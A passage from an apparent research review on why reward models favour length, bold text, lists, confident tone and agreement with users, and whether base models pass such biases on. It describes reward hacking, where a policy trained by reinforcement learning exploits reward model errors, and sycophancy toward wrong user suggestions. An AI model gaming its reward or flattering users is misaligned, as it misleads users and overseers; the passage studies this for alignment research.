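| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

The reward model favoured the four patterns that were more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones and disfavoured the two that were less common. The strength of its preferences also follows nearly the same order as the ratio of each pattern's share in preferred responses to its share in rejected ones. Only bold and lists change places, and their ratios are almost equal (1.38 and 1.39). We would expect this if the training data determined the model's formatting preferences. Other models built on Llama 3 8B also differed from FsfairX. ArmoRM, for example, was close to neutral on lists and emoji, though it preferred bold text 98% of the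 time.

The pattern doesn't always hold. Zephyr is a chatbot whose preference training gives it an implicit reward. In the dataset it learned from, bold text was slightly more common in preferred responses and exclamation marks were slightly less common, but Zephyr disfavoured bold text and favoured exclamation marks.

These percentages measure how often one version scored higher than the other, not by how much. Suppose raters choose the response with bold text in 60% of the pairs where only one response has it, and this effect is independent of everything else. A reward model with the right weight would add $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ points for bold text, so it would prefer the bold version of every response in the test, or 100% of the time. A preference of 95.5% is therefore compatible with a small and fully justified weight. To detect excess weight, researchers would have to compare the average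 score gap with the log-odds in the training data.

A second experiment shows how little data it takes to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset of at most 71,600 pairs. They then added a few pairs of responses that were identical except for the pattern, always marking the version with the pattern as preferred. The base model was the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, which they trained for one epoch:

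| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold after bold pairs | Prefers lists after list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The added 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. These pairs are unusually instructive because only the pattern can explain the label, and no other pairs contradict them. Real preference data are less one-sided. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a harder feature. If 500 pairs that differed only in correctness changed the model just as much, the result would reflect the clean data rather than any special availability of formatting.

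There is one hint that availability differs between bold text and lists. When Zhang and colleagues added equal amounts of bold and list pairs together, the preference for bold text tended to dominate, so they had to use twice as many list pairs to get similar preferences for both. But when they added very small amounts of each pattern separately, the model learned the preference for lists faster.

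The first row bears most directly on inheritance. The reward model preferred bold text 57.5% of the time even though the preference data contained none. With 200 test pairs, that is about two standard errors above an even split. The preference may come from the instruction-tuned base model, which itself tends to write responses with bold text and lists. If so, the inherited effect is small compared with the effect a few hundred training pairs can produce. The reward model showed no such preference for lists.

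### Confident tone

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects reward models' preferences, using response pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They added an instruction to give a confidence score from 0 to 10, then appended a random score to each response. In one condition, they compared two copies of the same response, one with a high score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether RewardBench marks the response as chosen or rejected. When the better response had the low score and the worse response had the high one, the models picked the worse response much more often than they did without scores.

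The preference for high confidence was the same for correct and incorrect answers. This is reasonable when the answer is correct, since "Confidence: 1" makes a correct answer less useful, but when the answer is incorrect, the version with the low confidence score should be preferred.

Preference data is very unlikely to have taught this directly, because the usual datasets generally contain neither requests for a confidence score nor responses that give one, according to Leng and colleagues. The reward models may instead have learned from preference pairs that assertive answers tend to win, then generalised to high confidence scores because the base model represents them similarly to assertive wording. Of the four cues, confident tone is the best candidate for an effect that depends on how the base model organises its representations, though nobody has tested that explanation for it.

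Fein and colleagues expressed uncertainty in words instead of a number. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer and compared it with a direct statement. Ideally, a reward model would score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged incorrect answer and a direct incorrect answer.

Hedging the correct answer reduced how often it beat a direct incorrect one by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five reward models. The paper's text gives this figure as a percentage, but its breakdown by model is in points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model, so progress on padding has not carried over to hedging. On the mathematics questions, the Skywork model built on Llama scored a hedged correct answer above a direct incorrect one only 26.5% of the time.

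Some penalty for hedging may be justified. People hedge when they are unsure, so a hedged answer in ordinary text is more likely to be wrong, and a reward model that cannot judge the answer itself should take this into account. If this explains the penalty, it should be smaller when the model can judge the answer. But on mathematics questions where the four newer models ranked the right answer first, they preferred its direct version to its hedged version at least 99.9% of the time. On questions where they did not rank the right answer first, they still preferred its direct version at least 99.4% of the time. These percentages count wins and do not measure the size of the penalty, which could have differed more between the two groups of questions.

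The preference also depends on the subject. Every model usually preferred direct incorrect answers to hedged incorrect ones. The only exception was the Allen Institute model on PlausibleQA, a set of general knowledge questions with believable wrong answers, where it preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time.

Fein and colleagues also appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct and incorrect answers and checked whether each reward model's preferred label matched its ability to pick the right answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and 0.001 for the DeBERTa model. They used words rather than numbers because some models favoured particular numbers on a scale, which may also have affected Leng and colleagues' results.

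It is less clear how strongly confident tone correlates with the labels in ordinary preference data than how strongly length or lists do. Zhang and colleagues found an affirmative tone in 7.3% of the responses that Chatbot Arena users preferred and 6.5% of those they rejected, but an affirmative tone expresses willingness rather than confidence.

### Agreement with the user

To detect agreement, a reward model has to compare the response with what the user wrote, whereas it can detect the other three cues from the response alone. Agreement is therefore less obviously a simple feature than length or bold text.

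Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether human raters reward sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset on 23 features, such as whether one response was more truthful or less assertive than the other. They then used logistic regression to predict the human labels from those features, with 71.3% accuracy on held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data was about as accurate.

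Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted which response was preferred, though not always the top one. The effect was small, since no single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6%. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this finding. It scored responses in hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and a third dataset using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied by dataset. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so agreement is partly a sign of quality.

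Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2. Selecting responses more strongly for high scores increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. When they changed the reward model's prompt so that the user explicitly asked for truthful answers, best-of-N sampling produced more truthful responses. The reward model could therefore distinguish truthful responses better than its usual scores reflected, which suggests that the relevant feature was intact but poorly weighted.

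Fein and colleagues measured agreement in current reward models with questions that have a known answer. They kept only questions for which a model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a suggestion to the user's message and recorded how often the model's top choice agreed with it:

| Reward model | Agrees with wrong suggestion | Agrees with right suggestion |
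|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Qwen3, 8B) | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen Institute (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Because of the filter, each model had already picked the right answer without a suggestion, so the errors in the first column are harder to justify as reasonable deference. But not all of these errors come from agreeing with the user. A correct suggestion should leave a correct choice unchanged, yet it reduced the DeBERTa model's accuracy from 100% to 60.2%. Any suggestion seems to make that model less accurate. The Allen Institute model shows deference most clearly, because it almost always kept the right answer when the user suggested it but switched more than half the time when the user suggested a different one.

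Some of this tendency may predate the preference data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares chatbots at successive stages of training and attributes sycophancy mainly to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and secondarily to preference training. The chatbots learned from preferences without a separate reward model, so the result doesn't show that reward models inherit sycophancy. But it means that the model a reward model is usually trained from may already associate agreement with how an assistant answers.

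### Reliance compared with human preference

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of four reward models and people on the same pairs of responses, testing five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 responses to exaggerate it. Rewriting also changes a response in unintended ways, so the model then rewrote each result without the feature, and the study compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair. The reward models started from different versions of Gemma and Llama, but all were trained on the same Skywork preference collection.

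Averaged over the five features, the difference in the feature had a correlation of −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the reward model's preference. People slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, while the reward models liked them. When wins are counted, a tiny justified weight can produce a large percentage, but that doesn't explain why the correlations have opposite signs.

The averages conceal large differences between features:

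- For list structure, reward models agreed with the human majority in about 85% of pairs. In the training data, raters chose the structured response in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response had a list, so the models had good reason to favour lists.
- For jargon, models and people disagreed in more than half the pairs. In the training data, raters chose the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one had it.
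- For vagueness, models and people also disagreed in more than half the pairs.
- For sycophancy, they disagreed in about 40% of the pairs, but the reward models did not favour flattering responses more often than people did.

This sycophancy test and the one by Fein and colleagues measure different things, so their results may not conflict, although they seem to. Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly added praise, such as telling the user that a question was insightful. Fein and colleagues tested whether a reward model would accept a wrong answer because the user had suggested it.

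Bharadwaj and colleagues also computed the correlation between each feature and the human labels in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation was about the same as on the rewritten pairs. This makes it harder to argue that the models simply copied a preference from the training data, and it is among the better evidence that they give these features excess weight. Jargon fits the pattern less well, since raters liked it more in the training data than in the rewritten pairs, where it was exaggerated and probably more noticeable.

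The measure counts a tie as a vote against the exaggerated version, which lowers the apparent human preference for all five features. The correlations also treat each feature separately. If vague responses in the training data tend to cover more topics, a reward model could favour vagueness because it has learned to reward coverage, even if vagueness does not correlate with the labels.

Verhoeven and colleagues approached the question from the training side, asking which pairs a reward model has to memorise. They trained the same model on 25 subsets of each of two human preference datasets, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. The difference between the two average probabilities of ranking the pair correctly measures how much the model memorised it:

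$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

They then used 84 features of each response, along with information about the users and chatbots, to predict these quantities. The reward models usually ranked unseen pairs correctly when the preferred response was longer, more complex or more compliant. When raters had preferred the shorter response or a refusal, the models tended to get the pair right only after training on it. Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralisation, meaning that the models memorise the exceptions in their training data and rely on length and compliance elsewhere.

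A reward model that misranks unseen conflict pairs isn't necessarily giving length too much weight. In the example of the 1,000 pairs about lead, a model that detects correctness with 70% reliability does best by choosing the longer response every time. It would misrank every unseen conflict pair and could get conflict pairs right only by memorising them, as Verhoeven and colleagues observed. Their results are also associations from a limited number of held-out runs, as they note.

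Agreement showed a different pattern from length. On both datasets, the models did much worse on unseen pairs in which only the preferred response adopted the user's framing without question, which means they underestimated how much raters would like that response.

### Raters, sampled responses and base models

A biased score can come from raters' preferences, the base model, or the way developers sampled the responses, which can make a cue correlate with quality. None of these measurements completely separates the three sources.

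In RLCD, the length bias clearly comes from sampling, because no rater compared the responses. The longer response was labeled as preferred in 63.1% of pairs purely because the prompt for helpful output produced longer text than the prompt for unhelpful output, and the reward model learned to score longer responses higher. The AlpacaEval data, which include answers from 258 chatbots, may contain a similar effect. If stronger chatbots use more bold text, it will be more common in preferred responses even if the judge ignores it.

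Verhoeven and colleagues found signs of this in PRISM, one of their two datasets, which contains responses from 21 different chatbots. The chatbot that wrote a response was the strongest predictor of what the reward models memorised. The reward models learned to favour the style of the chatbots that raters usually preferred, and they did badly on unseen pairs in which a less popular chatbot won. A chatbot's style includes its typical length and formatting, so a measured preference for lists could partly be a preference for the chatbots that write them.

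Zhang and colleagues found weaker formatting biases in UltraFeedback than in datasets with a single overall judgment. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. The researchers suggest that this directed attention away from format.

The reversal of length bias limits how much the base model can explain. Length is probably easy to read from all the base models involved. If that alone decided the outcome, all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested should have favoured padded solutions, but four did the opposite. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for verbose responses. They did not train the same base with and without the curated data, and the DeBERTa model also differs from the others in age and architecture. But the data are the most likely explanation,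 because Singhal and colleagues' reward models, which also started from a Llama model, strongly favoured length before such curation was common.

Curated data can therefore override an easily read cue, and even overcorrect for it. The overcorrection is compatible with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which availability affects how readily a reward model picks up a cue, while the labels determine whether its weight is positive or negative. Training data that slightly favoured concise answers could then have produced a larger length penalty than the labels justified.

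## Comparisons: the same data on different bases, and several models from one base

The training data can determine whether a reward model favours or penalises a cue. To find out what the base model contributes, researchers can train different base models on the same preference pairs. If the fourth link in the hypothesis holds, the resulting reward models should differ by base, and reward models built on the same base should make similar errors.

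### Love and freedom

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear difference between base models in the values that reward models favour, such as love or freedom. The reported difference is not about length, formatting, confident tone or agreement.

The 2025 paper *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* introduced a method of ranking single-token responses and used it to compare ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scores every token in its vocabulary as a response to a question that calls for a one-word answer, such as what the greatest thing ever is, and the tokens are then ranked by score. A reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both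 on the same preference data. The choice of base accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the ten models ranked the tokens.

Christian and colleagues measured the difference in values using a dictionary from psychology that lists words for agency (such as freedom, success and ability) and communion (such as love, family and friendship). They used ten public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, to score these words as answers to 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

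The Llama models ranked agency words higher as answers to "best" questions than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for "worst" questions. The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43.

The reversal matters because a reward model that merely favoured certain words would rank them higher whatever the question. Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less clear. The Llama models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma models did, whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst thing. The Gemma models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than the Llama models did, again for both questions. These differences may have more to do with the words than with values.

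The difference between the bases is also one of degree, since models from both had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Public reward models with different bases also differ in other ways, such as size. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama models have 3 or 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the base models, and then trained their own reward models.

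### The same preference in the base models

Christian and colleagues also ranked 82 nouns by how likely the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to answer with them. Agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words ranked higher in Gemma as the best thing, and the pattern again reversed for the worst thing. The pretrained-only versions showed the same pattern, so instruction tuning did not create it.

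They also compared the two models across all their shared tokens, using a method suggested by the mathematics of reinforcement learning. The usual training objective rewards a model for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Under this objective, the log-ratio of the final to the starting probabilities equals the reward, up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt. The log-ratio between any two language models can therefore serve as the implicit reward that would turn the first model into the second.

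In practice, the largest log-ratios belong to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ is its probability under Llama. To check the score, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority and confirmed that the score identified those words.

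Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50, and "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 21 combinations of three Gemma 2 models and seven Llama 3 models, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time. The gap generally grew with model size.

The double asterisk that begins bold text had the lowest score, −0.51. Gemma 2 2B was much more likely than Llama to begin its answer in bold, though the larger Gemma models showed almost no such difference. Bold text is one of the four cues, and it would be easy to check whether reward models built on Gemma 2 2B favour it more than other reward models do.

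None of these comparisons measures decodability, since the hidden states of Gemma and Llama may separate love from freedom equally well. The reward models seem to inherit a preference, but it is unclear how, because developers replace the layer that produces the probabilities with a new reward head. Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism open. One possibility is that the hidden state after a response still contains information about how expected the response was. If preferred responses in the training data tend to be ones the base model would expect, the new head could learn to reward expectedness.

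If that were the mechanism, reward models should favour whole responses to which their own base model assigns high probability. Fein and colleagues found little sign of this in their five reward models. They took 4,800 responses written by 24 language models. For each of ten language models, they computed how probable each response was under that model compared with the other nine, then correlated this relative probability with the reward.

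All five reward models had their highest correlation, between 0.18 and 0.37, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not the base of any of them. The Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.19 with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, but the one built on Qwen3 8B had almost the same correlation, 0.17. With Qwen3 8B, the correlations were 0.08 for the Llama-based model and 0.06 for the Qwen-based one. A difference between bases that is visible in one-word answers may be too small to detect in long responses, which differ in many other ways. Fein and colleagues also cite Malik and colleagues, who found that reward models rank responses from their own base model's family slightly higher on average.

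### Training different bases on identical data

In their controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same settings. They used low-rank adaptation, the Bradley-Terry loss and two passes over about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each reward model and scored the whole vocabulary.

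The gap between the two reward models was widest at the first of these checkpoints. It narrowed over the first four, and the rankings stabilised about a third of the way through training with a gap remaining. During training, the Gemma model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". The preference data thus made the two models' rankings more similar but did not eliminate the difference.

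To test the effect of more data, Christian and colleagues trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. The amount of data mattered more than its source, and they estimate that it takes about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Gemma and Llama. Larger datasets also meant longer training, from about 1,600 updates for the smallest to 13,000 for the largest. But the Skywork rankings stabilised early, so extra updates on the same pairs would probably not have been enough.

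The reward model built on a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one. The gap between it and the Llama model did not narrow at all during training on the Skywork pairs, and remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. The gap between Gemma and Llama also persists in some regularised reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 pairs.

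The reward models were trained on identical pairs, so the labels cannot explain why they differ. This is good evidence for the fourth link, that reward models inherit tendencies from their base. It is weaker evidence for the third, that easily read cues get more weight than the data warrant, because there is no correct answer to what the greatest thing ever is, and Christian and colleagues did not measure how well agency or communion predicted the labels. They also used fixed random seeds, so the results do not show how much the gap would vary between training runs.

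### Reward models that converge

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, studied a different bias, and their results point the other way. They put statements such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" before a response and observed the effect on a reward model's preferences. They built reward models on seven base models with 350 million to 13 billion parameters. Each reward model received both responses in a single input, once in each order, instead of scoring them separately.

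Much of the training data came from Reddit forums, where upvotes show which of two comments people preferred. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal advice forum scored a comment higher with "I am a woman" in front of it than without it 98.8% of the time. The model's accuracy was normally 79%, but fell by 18 points when only the worse comment had the prefix.

To see whether this came from the base models, Kumar, He and colleagues asked each base model which of two responses was better and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". Each base model had its own preferences. Flan-T5-large, for instance, strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", and Falcon 7B preferred "hispanic" to "white". After training on the Reddit data, the reward models all favoured "woman" over "man" and over no prefix. Their preferences on race also became more alike, though less consistently.

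The direction of the bias depended on the dataset. When Kumar, He and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data, in which chatbots wrote the responses, the models gave higher scores to text with no prefix than to text with either gender prefix. They conclude that the biases come largely from the preference data.

Comparing the base models before and after training is imperfect because answering a question and producing a score are different tasks. But the agreement among the trained models and the contrast between datasets don't depend on that comparison, and together they are strong evidence that the data determined the direction.

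The size of the bias still varied with the base. Five of the seven reward models had almost the same accuracy on the legal advice data. The last two columns show the average change in accuracy, up or down, across combinations of prefixes:

| Base model | Accuracy | Change with gender prefixes (points) | Change with race prefixes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 79.45% | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Flan-T5-large | 79.48% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
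| Llama 7B | 79.11% | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| Falcon 7B | 79.35% | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.06% | 5.3 | 5.4 |

The gender prefixes affected the GPT-J model's accuracy 2.6 times as much as the Llama 2 7B model's, although both were trained on the same data and were equally accurate. The hypothesis predicts this difference if the prefixes are more available in GPT-J. But Kumar, He and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each base and did not measure how extractable the prefixes were, so the table can't show that availability caused the difference.

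### When the base should matter

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they use different standards. Kumar, He and colleagues count reward models as converging if they favour the same prefix, even if the strength of the preference differs. By that standard, the Gemma and Llama reward models agree too, since both have more communion words than agency words among their top ten tokens. Christian and colleagues use a stricter test, which measures how far apart the rankings are.

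The different results may come from how often the training pairs differ in the relevant feature. Reddit comments often include personal statements, so many Reddit pairs probably bear on whether such statements are welcome. Few pairs in a typical preference dataset would contrast love with freedom. The amount of preference data does not explain the results, since the Reddit datasets each have on the order of 10,000 pairs, far fewer than the 77,000 Skywork pairs that left a gap between the Gemma and Llama models.

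A simple linear model shows how much this could matter. Suppose two reward models initially differ by $d_0$ in the weight they give a feature. The feature differs by one unit in a share $q$ of the preference pairs and is unrelated to other features. While the score gaps are still small, the difference after $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ is about

$$d(t) \approx d_0\, e^{-\eta q t / 4}$$

The factor of 4 appears because the slope of $\sigma$ at a tie is one quarter. If the feature differs in every pair, training might reduce the difference to 5% of its initial value. The same amount of training would leave 97% of the difference if the feature differed in only 1% of pairs. In this model, the labels determine where both weights would eventually end up, but brief training may stop long before they get there.

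By this reasoning, the base should have little influence on how a reward model treats length, because the responses in nearly every pair differ in length. It could have more influence in cases that are rare in the data, such as when a response states a confidence score or a user suggests a wrong answer. The linear model leaves out differences in how the bases represent a feature, which also affect how quickly training changes the feature's weight.

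### The same pipeline on different bases

The Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues tested allow a rough check, because they share a training pipeline but not a base. Overall, the model built on Qwen3 8B agreed with wrong suggestions least often (23.7%), followed by those built on Llama 3.1 8B (30.8%) and Qwen3 0.6B (43.1%). A breakdown by question set gives a less tidy picture:

| Questions | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 0.6B |
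|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 25.2% | 51.0% | 59.6% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 21.9% | 23.9% | 34.6% |
| General knowledge (PlausibleQA) | 19.5% | 11.7% | 33.6% |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BigBench) | 36.5% | 30.5% | 54.5% |

The Llama model was much more deferential than the larger Qwen model on mathematics, about equally deferential on academic subjects, and less deferential on the other two sets. If Llama simply made agreement easier to detect, we would expect it to be more deferential on all four sets.

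Differences in mathematical ability are a more likely explanation. In the test with concise solutions, the larger Qwen model picked the correct solution more often than the Llama model (84.9% against 75.2%). Each reward model had answered the questions in the table correctly without a suggestion, but perhaps by a narrow margin, which a user's suggestion could more easily overturn. The base would still affect the error, but through how well it represents correctness rather than how available agreement is.

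Size is a further confound, since the most deferential of the three models is also by far the smallest. Comparing pairs of reward models that have something in common gives a sense of proportion. The table shows how far apart each pair is, in percentage points, on three tests. The last row compares the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B with the Allen Institute's model on the same base:

| What differs | Agreement with wrong suggestions | Accuracy lost when the correct solution is padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
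|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Qwen3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B) | 7.1 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Size (Qwen3 0.6B or 8B) | 19.4 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Developer and training data | 27.5 | 17.5 | 4.5 |

Developer and training data made the largest difference on agreement and padding, and size made the largest difference on hedging. Changing the base at a fixed size never had the largest effect. The base comparison covers only two bases, each with one reward model from the shared pipeline, so another pair might differ more. Fein and colleagues give narrow confidence intervals for agreement, but these account only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs.

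The results do not clearly support the idea that the base matters less for cues that often differ within pairs. Across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models had similar correlations between score and length (0.27 and 0.30), which fits this idea. But the bases differed almost as much on padding as on agreement.

### Ensembles from one base and from several

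If reward models inherit errors from their bases, combining several reward models should help more when their bases differ. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with reward models whose bases came from five pretraining runs that differed only in the random seed. The bases were versions of T5, an early language model from Google, at three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

They built two types of ensemble, each with five members. In a *fine-tune ensemble*, the members start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the random seed used for reward training. In a *pretrain ensemble*, each member starts from a different pretraining run. An ensemble's score could be the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation of its members' scores. The last option penalises responses on which the members disagree.

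Scores from separate models are not automatically comparable, because the Bradley-Terry loss allows each model to add a different constant for every prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty to the loss:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r)\big)^2$$

where $\eta$ is now a small positive constant. This pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite values around zero, so every member uses roughly the same baseline.

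They used the reward models to choose the best of several sampled summaries of each Reddit post. A larger T5 reward model then compared each chosen summary with one from the original summariser. With single reward models of 3 billion parameters, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with a fine-tune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble, both using the mean score. More than half of the gain therefore required different pretraining runs.

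The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it might have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore prompted PaLM 2, a Google model not trained on those data, as a second judge. PaLM 2 also rated the pretrain ensemble significantly above the fine-tune ensemble on summaries. With best-of-N sampling on chatbot responses, the two types of ensemble did not differ significantly, though both did significantly better than single models.

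PaLM 2 also revealed more *reward hacking* during reinforcement learning, where the policy (the model being trained) exploits errors in its reward model. So a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward model can miss errors that an independent judge detects. A judge that shares the reward model's base may miss them too. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, and used one to train a chatbot and the other to check it. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the two bases were pretrained on the same data, so the check may have understated reward hacking.

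### Why correlated errors limit averaging

Suppose each of $n$ reward models has an error with variance $s^2$ on a response, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average has $n$ terms of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ terms of $\rho s^2$, all divided by $n^2$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\rho s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

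With five members and an error correlation of 0.6, the variance of the ensemble's average error is $0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68$ of one member's variance. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.2. Adding members to the correlated ensemble reduces the second term, but the total never falls below 0.6.

Reducing the correlation between ensemble members is more effective than adding members. The average of five reward models with a correlation of 0.5 has a variance of 0.6. An ensemble with a correlation of 0.6 would need infinitely many members to match that. Different pretraining runs can therefore be worth their cost, even if they make the members only slightly less alike.

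The correlation matters even more when a developer selects responses by their score. Suppose sixteen responses are equally good, and their errors are normally distributed and independent across responses. The response with the highest score from a single reward model is overrated by 1.77$s$ on average, because selection favours positive errors. With five members and a correlation of 0.6, this falls only to 1.46$s$, whereas five independent members would reduce it to 0.79$s$.

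Pretraining a separate base for every ensemble member takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a design in which several linear heads share one base model, and cites a comparison in which ensembles of low-rank adapters were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. Adapters can change the representation separately for each member, whereas linear heads on a shared base all take the same hidden states as input. But in both designs the members start from the same pretrained model, as they do in a fine-tune ensemble.

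### Errors that every member shared

Even the pretrain ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues identified several ways in which reinforcement learning changed the outputs, whether it used the ensemble or its individual members:

- **Lists:** About half of the chatbot's responses ended up in list format when it trained against the ensemble, and the same happened with three of the five members. In the preference data, only about 8% of responses had this format.
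- **Length:** Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long with the ensemble.
- **Copying:** The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with the original post, not necessarily in one unbroken stretch, also doubled.
- **Missing detail:** When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

Averaging can't correct an error that all the members make. If every member overrates lists by an amount $b$, so does the ensemble, and its mean squared error on a response with a list is

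$$b^2 + s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With $b = s = 1$ and a correlation of 0.6, five members reduce this only from 2 to 1.68. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores doesn't help either, because it penalises disagreement and the members agree. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning takes the policy's responses so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

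The labels partly explain the increase in length and copying, since raters slightly preferred longer summaries and those that copied more. Lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common in preferred and rejected responses. The labels may still have favoured something that tends to come with lists, such as covering more points. Or lists may be so easy to detect from any pretrained language model's representations that every reward model gave them too much weight.

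Comparing pretraining seeds cannot distinguish these explanations, because all the members shared an architecture, a pretraining corpus and a set of preference pairs. Comparing different families of base models, as Christian and colleagues did, would vary the architecture and corpus. But if length and lists are easy to read from every base model, the reward models built on them could all overweight these cues equally, and comparing them would show no difference. To detect this error, researchers have to vary how available a cue is within one base model, or compare each reward model's reliance on the cue with what its training data justify.

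## Interventions in training: data, regularisation and the form of the reward

Methods for training more robust reward models can also test the inherited-shortcut hypothesis, because they vary factors that comparisons between base models hold fixed. Some methods change how well a shortcut cue predicts the labels. Others limit how far fine-tuning alters the pretrained features, or change how the model computes its score. A study of these methods tests the hypothesis only if it also measures how much the trained model relies on the cue. Most studies report benchmark accuracy instead, which can rise for other reasons.

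### Adding pairs that contradict the cue

If a reward model relies on a cue because the cue predicts the labels, developers can add training pairs in which it doesn't. They can do this through counterfactual augmentation, which means editing a response to change one feature and training on the result. Bharadwaj and colleagues use this method against the biases they measured in reward models. They target specific features because general-purpose edits can be too alike to help.

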